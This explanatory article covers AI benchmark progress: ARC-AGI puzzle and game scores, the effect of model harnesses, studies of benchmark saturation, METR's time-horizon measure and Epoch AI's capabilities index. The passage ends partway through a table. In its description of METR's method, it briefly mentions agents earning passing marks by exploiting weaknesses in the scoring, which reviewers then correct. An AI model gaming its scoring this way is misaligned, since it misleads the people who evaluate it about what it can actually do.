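A model's results in science and mathematics depend partly on how much text it was trained on. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles that require almost no knowledge. In the accompanying paper, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By that definition, doing well at a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence. The puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1, from "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

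### A small example

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this made-up example, G is grey, R is red, B is blue, Y is yellow, and a dot is an empty cell:

```
Example 1:   R . . .        . . . .
             . . G .   →    . . R .
             . G G .        . R R .
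```

Example 2:   B . . .        . . . .
             . G G G   →    . B B B
             . . . .        . . . .

New grid:    Y . . .
             . . G .   →    ?
             . . G G
```

1. In both examples the grey shape stays where it is and changes colour. "Grey turns red" would fit the first pair, but the second pair rules it out.
2. The new colour is that of the cell in the top left corner, and the corner cell then disappears.
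3. In the new grid, the three grey cells must therefore turn yellow and the corner must become empty.

Real puzzles have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

Chollet designed the puzzles to block two shortcuts. A system cannot recall the answers, because each puzzle has its own rule and the official scores come from puzzles that are not public. It also cannot learn a rule from statistical patterns in large amounts of data, because each puzzle has only a few examples. The rules rely on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as symmetry and the persistence of objects.

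People find the puzzles easy. They take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every puzzle.

### ARC-AGI-1: five years of low scores

The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Over the same four years, models went from poor to very good on most tests of knowledge.

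The best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024 (ARC Prize, 2024). Much of this gain came from test-time training, in which a system briefly retrains itself on a puzzle's examples before answering.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did far better that December. With six attempts per puzzle, it scored 75.7% and cost about $27 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% and cost $4,560 per puzzle, whereas ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. The second run used about 170 times as much computation as the first and made about half as many mistakes (12.5% compared with 24.3%).

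OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, which gave it practice with the format. The weaker version that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting, still about ten times GPT-4o's score.

Current models have saturated the test. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google between June and November 2026 all score exactly 98.5%. They probably all miss the same one or two puzzles, which may be ambiguous or faulty.

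### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to 95.8%

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same format, but its rules have several steps, each depending on the result of the one before. People need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two people had solved.

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
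|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

The first score is effectively zero, because *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats anything below 5% as noise.

Cheap systems improved almost as much. ARC Prize's yearly contest limits entrants to modest hardware without internet access. The 2025 winner solved 24% of the puzzles at $0.20 each, according to ARC Prize (2025), while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a year later the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

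Some of this progress came from practice on similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions by program and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 received grids of plain numbers and a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as "green" and 6 as "magenta", the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

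That shows familiarity with the format, but not how many points the familiarity was worth. The 2026 contest gives a better idea. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Frontier models are thousands of times larger. If a model that small can beat the previous year's winning score, a score in the thirties requires little general ability. Nobody has shown that narrow practice alone can reach 95%.

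### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The designers took precautions against shortcuts. A program making a million random moves must not beat any level after the first. To check that two games were different enough, they tested whether one program could solve both and still be less than half as long as two separate programs.

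The score depends on whether the AI system completes each level and how many moves it makes, and thinking does not count as a move. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. According to *VISTA* (2026), a system that matches the baseline gets 100% for the level. It gets up to 115% for using fewer moves, less than 100% for using more, and nothing for an unfinished level.

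A total of 100% is a demanding standard that most of the testers would probably have missed. The baseline excludes everyone who failed a level, and half of those who succeeded needed at least the median number of moves. ARC Prize also removed or revised games that proved too hard for people, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

At launch, the best frontier model scored 0.51%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1% when ARC Prize analysed 160 of their games. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, although it was already above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%.

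### Why GPT-6.2 Astra has two scores

The 100% comes from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On ARC Prize's standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

A game can take hundreds of moves, and a model has to be called again and again as it plays. The setups differ in what the model retains between these calls:

- On the standard setup, it keeps only the notes that it chooses to write down. Its other reasoning is lost.
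- On the adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning. When the record grows too long, software condenses the older parts, which is known as compaction.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

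Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz gave its score as 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), and Faisal gave 81.2% in December.

OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with effort set to "none" and 62.7% on the standard setup at maximum effort, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best run on the adapted setup cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 on the standard one.

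Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different setups, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. But the headline goes too far in attributing the whole gain to the setup. On the standard setup alone, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. If the adapted setup roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, that model would still have scored only about 23% on the private games.

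The figure from the standard setup is better for comparing companies because every model plays under the same conditions, but the adapted setup is fairer for comparing AI with people, who do not forget their reasoning between moves. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it learned to win.

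Other software can help even more than memory does. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened on screen, and use it to plan moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, this reached about 99% on the public games, compared with 13.33% for the best frontier model without such help at the time. If a game scored below 80%, the method reran it with the stronger model and kept the better result, so the 99% figure is somewhat inflated.

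By December this kind of play no longer required a frontier model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Chinese model. The entry keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours, running on a single graphics card with no internet access.

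ARC Prize does not regard any of this as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most real-world situations. Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans for early 2027, is meant to test the invention of new ideas. Most people do not find that easy, so the choice may be a sign that puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI are becoming difficult to find.

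### From release to the human baseline

The three ARC-AGI versions lasted for less and less time. The table sets them beside four other tests, with one reasonable human baseline for each:

| Test | Release | Early AI score | Human baseline | Crossing | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2010 | 71.8% | 94.9% | 2015 | about 60 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | about 20% | 98% | June 2026 at the latest | up to 79 |
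| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | 90% | September 2024 | 42 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 31% | 69.7% | September 2024 | 10 |
| MMMU | November 2023 | 56% | 82.6% | April 2025 | 17 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% | 95% | November 2026 | 20 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 100% | November 2026 | 8 |

The 95% for ARC-AGI-2 is Chollet's pre-release estimate of what a smart person would score without training. On ARC-AGI-3, AI has matched the baseline, which it cannot exceed, but not yet on the standard setup.

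Other baselines would change several rows. MMMU lasted 10 months measured against its weakest group of students and at least 27 against its best. GPQA Diamond lasted up to 17 months, depending on which experts set the baseline and who tested the models. ARC-AGI-1 lasted 61 months if the threshold is the 85% that ARC Prize set for its grand prize.

Every test in the table from before 2023 lasted at least three years, while every later one lasted less than two. Much of this difference has other causes, so it doesn't show that AI now passes any new test several times faster than it used to.

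AI models often pass several tests at around the same time. Between September and December 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning models passed human baselines on MATH, GPQA Diamond and MMMU, as well as the 85% threshold on ARC-AGI-1. The lifetimes of these four tests range from 10 to 61 months, mainly because the tests came out over a span of four years. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 likewise came out a year apart, and models passed both in the same month.

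A second cause is that recent tests have not had time to last long. A test from March 2026 can only appear in a December 2026 list of beaten tests if AI beat it within nine months. A fair average would also include recent tests on which people are still ahead, and nobody knows yet how long those will last.

How long a test lasts also depends on how far below people AI starts. GPT-4V was only 20 points below the weakest group of students when MMMU came out, so catching up quickly there was less impressive than on a test where AI started near zero. But a small starting gap cannot explain the fast progress on ARC-AGI-2, where AI started further below people than it did on MATH and caught up in less than half the time.

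### Tests chosen because models fail them

Researchers usually build a test around what current models cannot do. Humanity's Last Exam is an extreme case, since it filtered out questions that models could answer. ARC Prize instead removed tasks that people could not solve from its tests. Both practices widen the gap between AI and people on the day of release.

A test built around a deep weakness in models should last longer than one built from a random sample of tasks, but if the weakness is shallow, the next generation of models may overcome it at once. ARC-AGI-3 seems to have exposed both kinds. Models lost many points because the standard setup discarded their reasoning, which was quick to fix, but they also had to become much better at working out unfamiliar rules.

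Popular tests also attract people who want to beat them. ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that changed their plans in 2024 to work on ARC-AGI-1, and of several large laboratories that had begun internal projects. Its contests drew about 1,450 teams in 2025 and 8,466 in 2026. Scores on a test that gets this much attention probably rise faster than the underlying ability, and a list of famous tests includes only tests like this.

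### Studies of many tests

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collected results for 3,765 image and language benchmarks, which avoids the problem of picking famous examples. Many quickly came close to saturation, and many others were never widely used. Rapid saturation was thus already common before 2023.

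The newest large study is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which covers 60 text-based tests. For each test, Akhtar and colleagues take the highest score *s*₁ and the fifth-highest *s*₅ and compute

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) ÷ SE

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

where SE is the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues count a value of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 tests reached it.

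That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate uncertainty. They use the square root of the number of questions, to stop very large tests from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test with 10,000 questions. Counting it as 100 questions gives an uncertainty of 4 points and an index of 0.78, so the test is classed as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the uncertainty is 0.4 points and the index is practically zero. When the team used the full number of questions for every test in the sample, the ranking stayed much the same, but only 18% of the tests remained in the same category.

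The index can also be high when all five models do equally badly, so it does not show how many tests AI has mastered.

A test's age made surprisingly little difference to whether it was saturated. Of the tests less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Older tests have had much more time to saturate, so if the speed were the same in every period, far more of them should be saturated. The small gap therefore fits the idea that newer tests saturate faster. It would also appear if the top models scored close together from the start on many new tests, and data from a single point in time can't distinguish the two explanations.

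The study also found that tests with more citations were not significantly more saturated after accounting for age. This is some evidence against the idea that popularity makes tests saturate faster, but most of the 60 tests were already well known, so there were few neglected ones for comparison. Keeping the questions private also seemed to make no difference, though only four of the tests were private.

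Stanford HAI goes further in its 2026 report, saying that tests meant to be challenging for years are saturated in months. Its example is the fast rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam, but those scores were still far from saturation. Later in the same chapter, it says harder tests stay useful for "only a few years".

Ott and colleagues also found that gains on many tasks came in unforeseen bursts. The crossings of late 2024 and late 2026 follow the same pattern, so an average lifetime is a poor guide to how long any particular new test will last.

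## The length of software tasks AI can finish

SWE-bench Verified is a well-known test of whether AI can repair real software. It has 500 tasks from large open-source projects such as Django, which runs websites, and Matplotlib, which draws charts. In each task, an AI system receives the project's code and a report of a fault. The system edits the code, and automated tests then check whether the fault is gone and the rest of the code still works.

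OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33% of the tasks when the benchmark came out in August 2024. In a forum comment on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), Aaron Staley put the best score at about 64% in the spring of 2025 and 75% that August. By February 2026 it was 76.8%, according to Stanford HAI. With 500 tasks, the standard error at that level is about two points, so the last gain could be due to chance. The test could no longer reliably rank the best models of early 2026. Because the projects are public, a model's training data may also have included the human-written fixes.

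Even a perfect score would show only that AI can do repairs of this size, not how much larger a job the same system could handle.

### Measuring ability in hours

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, proposed a different kind of score. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the system has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. The measure comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, who used 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Five of them show the range:

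| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data to a new format, using only examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours |

The method has five steps:

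1. METR pays professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need 40, 60 and 90 minutes, it is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, or 60 minutes.
2. An AI agent attempts the same task several times. METR used about eight runs in 2025 and now uses six.
3. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent got a passing mark by exploiting a weakness in the scoring, and correct those marks.
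4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

With logarithms to base 2, the curve is

P(success) = σ(*β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function from the Rasch model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracketed term is zero and the probability is one half.

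Suppose an agent attempts three tasks six times each:

| Human time | Successful runs | Observed rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 of 6 | 83% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 4 of 6 | 67% | 63% |
| 4 hours | 2 of 6 | 33% | 35% |

The best fit has *h* = 115 minutes and *β* = 0.59, so the 50% horizon is just under two hours. For an 80% chance of success, the expression in the outer brackets must equal the natural logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, which is 1.39. Dividing this by *β* gives 2.36, so the 80% horizon is 115 minutes halved 2.36 times, or about 22 minutes.

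Real agents show a similar gap. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For GPT-5, tdo gives METR's original figures as 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon, so the model would still fail about one in five 25-minute tasks.

### How to read a horizon

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

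The time horizon is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for AI, so it cannot predict whether an agent will finish a particular task, and the chance of success is not 50% on every two-hour task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across runs on the rest.

The people in the comparison also lack the familiarity with the project that most employees have. Kwa and colleagues tested this on repairs to METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. At those ratios, a two-hour task on METR's scale might take someone who knows the code 7 to 24 minutes.

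### Doubling times since 2019

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date for 12 frontier models, and the points lay close to a straight line, which means the growth was exponential. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The doubling time for 80% horizons was almost the same, at 204 days. An increase of the same number of minutes each year fitted the data much worse.

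In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the 170 tasks with a set of 228 and remeasured 14 models. The choice of tasks and of starting year both affect the trend:

| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original tasks | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
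| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17 times |

The second and third rows share most of their models, so the difference between the rows comes mainly from the tasks. On the revised set, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the increase between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The 95% interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days. The 89-day figure is less certain because it depends on few models.

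In both sets of tasks, though, the horizon doubled faster after 2023 than over the whole period since 2019. Individual models show how far it has come:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
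| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

(All the measurements except the last are from the January revision. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which changed its measurements.) The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in a little more than three years, or roughly one every four and a half months, in line with the 131-day trend.

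### Why the scale ran out at 16 hours

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Estimating the 50% point requires some tasks that the agent usually completes and some that it usually fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes about 30 hours, well short of the 55 hours at the top of Mythos Preview's interval.

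Near that limit, an agent completes nearly every task, so its horizon depends on a handful of failures, and one broken task or lucky run can move it by hours. The human times are also least reliable for the long tasks, because METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the other 26.

METR gave no task-length estimate for the next models. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The tasks were too easy to provide one, and Mythos 5 completed some that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated. METR judged the results consistent with a model roughly on trend, partly because of information from Anthropic.

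In September, METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 and called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a program can check. METR based this mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on what Anthropic told it. This evidence is weaker than a score on 228 tasks because it depends partly on the developer's own account, but by then those tasks could no longer measure such models.

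### The update of November 2026

On November 20, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The measurements included tasks that would take people much longer than those in the old set, and also more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update also adds a combined measure, the MCI, alongside the time horizon.

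*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that public models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, shorter than the 4.3 months in the January revision. These figures fit the earlier ones. If Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours in the spring and GPT-6 Astra had one of about 40 hours in September, the horizon doubled 1.3 times in roughly five months. This is only a rough check, because the old and new tasks differ. Models still did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding.

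Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as Faisal notes. The longest horizons therefore depend on tasks that hardly anyone has been timed doing. An obvious reason is the amount of expert work that timing requires. People typically made about four attempts at each task in the older set, and four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours. The whole 2025 study used 2,529 hours for more than 800 attempts, which would be enough for about 16 tasks of that length.

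### Horizons outside software

A July 2025 METR study of other kinds of tasks found similar exponential growth in several fields but very different horizons at any one time. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model with a horizon of hours in one field may have a horizon of minutes or seconds in another.

The horizon measure does not work for some tasks. It depends on longer tasks being harder for AI, but in the July study, the time people needed to answer questions about videos had little connection with whether AI could answer them. In such cases the curve is nearly flat, and the point where it crosses 50% means very little.

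Errors in the human times can also distort the trend, as Kwa and colleagues found when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. The horizon there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The times for SWE-bench Verified were estimates for an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code, and they were especially low for the easiest repairs. Suppose an older model can do repairs that take a contractor 20 minutes but are labeled as 5, and a newer one can do repairs that take 80 minutes and are labeled correctly. The true horizon has doubled twice, but it appears to have gone from 5 to 80 minutes, which is four doublings and halves the measured doubling time.

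### Few long tasks, on known topics

Critics pointed out early on that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where most of the progress in 2025 took place. Many of these were cybersecurity tasks, so weakness in that field alone could greatly shorten a model's measured horizon.

METR's larger task set partly resolves this. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and most of the new horizons fall within the old intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Kwa and colleagues also argue that the trend is more certain than any single horizon, because a set with unusually easy tasks would raise every model's horizon but change the growth from one model to the next much less.

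METR has published what its tasks are about, so a company could still deliberately train its models on those subjects, such as cybersecurity competitions and machine-learning code. That would raise the horizon without an equal gain in other software work. METR keeps many of the tasks themselves private, however. On unpublished repairs to METR's own software, agents did about as well as predicted from the time contractors took, so memorised answers cannot explain the horizons of early 2025. That check was small and predates the newest models, so it cannot rule out heavier training of this kind since then.

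### How long the tasks really take people

The horizon can only be as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the 2025 study, and METR leaves the failures out of its averages. If one person finishes a task in three hours and another fails after ten, METR records the task's length as three hours. For 29% of the tasks in the revised set, METR had no usable measurements and used an expert's estimate instead.

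In November 2026 a pseudonymous researcher, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with these uncertainties included:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Intervals for the horizons become 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
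| Any of the variations tried | Doubling times change by less than 10% |

The result in the last row follows because the trend depends on the ratio between horizons. If every task really took 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, GPT-4's horizon would be 8 minutes instead of 3.5, and Claude Opus 4.5's would be over 12 hours instead of 5 hours 20 minutes. The second would still be about 91 times the first, so the number of doublings between them would be the same.

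An error of that size would move the date AI reached any given horizon by 1.2 doubling times, or about five months at the 131-day rate. That is a large error in an estimate of what a model can do today, but a fairly small one in a seven-year trend.

ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias, because METR has not released the necessary data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, its times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for easy ones. Recent models' horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. METR suspects that the horizons are instead too high, because its contractors start without the background a professional normally has and so take longer.

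### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian examined a more basic assumption behind METR's curve, that every doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty for AI, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 8 hours to 16. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks largely from which of 26 AI systems completed it, then plotted difficulty against human time without requiring the line to be straight.

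The line was close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task in METR's set is only slightly harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Of the eight or so doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, about three fall in this flat part.

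Their curve was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks it had not been fitted to. It changed the horizons most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, and rescaled it to fit METR's chart, the points were almost identical to METR's, so the steady rise does not depend on the assumption about time. It is less certain that a given level of ability corresponds to a particular number of human hours. They also warn that the straight line may not continue for tasks longer than those in the existing set. If week-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, the horizon could rise sharply with only a small gain in ability. If they are much more difficult, it could stall while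 models keep improving.

### Clean tasks with automatic scoring

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. They have complete instructions, a program can check the result, and they seldom involve other people. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 ways in which real work tends to be messier, such as limited resources or conditions that change during the work, and rated their longer tasks on each. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length.

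They also found that performance on the messier half improved at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau. This is better evidence for the trend than for the level, since AI may be worse at messy work than the headline horizon suggests and still be improving at it just as fast. But a program could score even the messier tasks, so the results can't show how AI performs when nobody has written down what a good result is.

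The results also depend on how the work is scored. METR later found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of only running automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still need more work before anyone would accept it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's chart implies.

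## One index from many tests: did progress speed up in 2024?

METR's time horizon is based almost entirely on software tasks. Most other tests cover only a short stretch of progress because they are too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, and o1 and o3 would both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. Neither test can measure the full progress from GPT-2 to o3.

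*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives these examples and describes a way to combine many tests into one scale. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind wrote the paper, and Epoch AI uses the method to give each model a single score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### One scale for models and tests

The method gives each model an ability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. It then assumes that

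expected score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Rasch model. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how quickly scores rise with ability, so a steep test goes from very hard to nearly saturated over a narrow range.

Suppose there are two models, with abilities of 130 and 150, and two tests:

| | Easy test (difficulty 125, slope 0.2) | Hard test (difficulty 150, slope 0.1) |
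|---|---|---|
| Older model, ability 130 | 73% | 12% |
| Newer model, ability 150 | 99% | 50% |

For the older model on the easy test, the calculation is 0.2 × (130 − 125) = 1, and σ(1) is 73%. If a third model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, its ability must be 160, because 0.1 × (160 − 150) is also 1. That is 30 points above the older model, even if the older model never took the hard test. The easy test could not have shown the latest improvement, because a model with an ability of 160 would score 99.9% on it, less than a percentage point above the newer model's score.

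Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties and slopes in advance, so a program adjusts all of them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and test. They left out models with scores on three tests or fewer, because the method works only if enough models have scores on the same tests.

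The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 100 to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

One number describes most models fairly well. On tests with more than 40 results, the formula explained about 81% of the variation in scores. It did worse for models with unusual strengths. Claude models, for example, beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and fell short on GeoBench, which uses images. The choice of tests had little effect on the estimated pace of progress. When Ho and colleagues dropped tests at random and refitted the index 100 times, the yearly gain changed by no more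 than about a fifth in nearly every run.

They also checked whether companies had trained their models to score well on popular tests. Measured ability was slightly higher on tests that AI companies report publicly than on tests they ignore. The difference was equal to about two and a half months of progress and could easily have arisen by chance.

### From 8 points a year to 15

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting two joined straight lines to the abilities of models that led the index when they came out. The lines fit best with the bend in April 2024, and the slope after it was 1.95 times the slope before, just short of their threshold of 2 for an acceleration. Even that threshold is lenient, since the method gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average when they ran it on simulated data in which progress never sped up.

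Epoch AI then did a similar analysis with data from December 2021 to December 2025:

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
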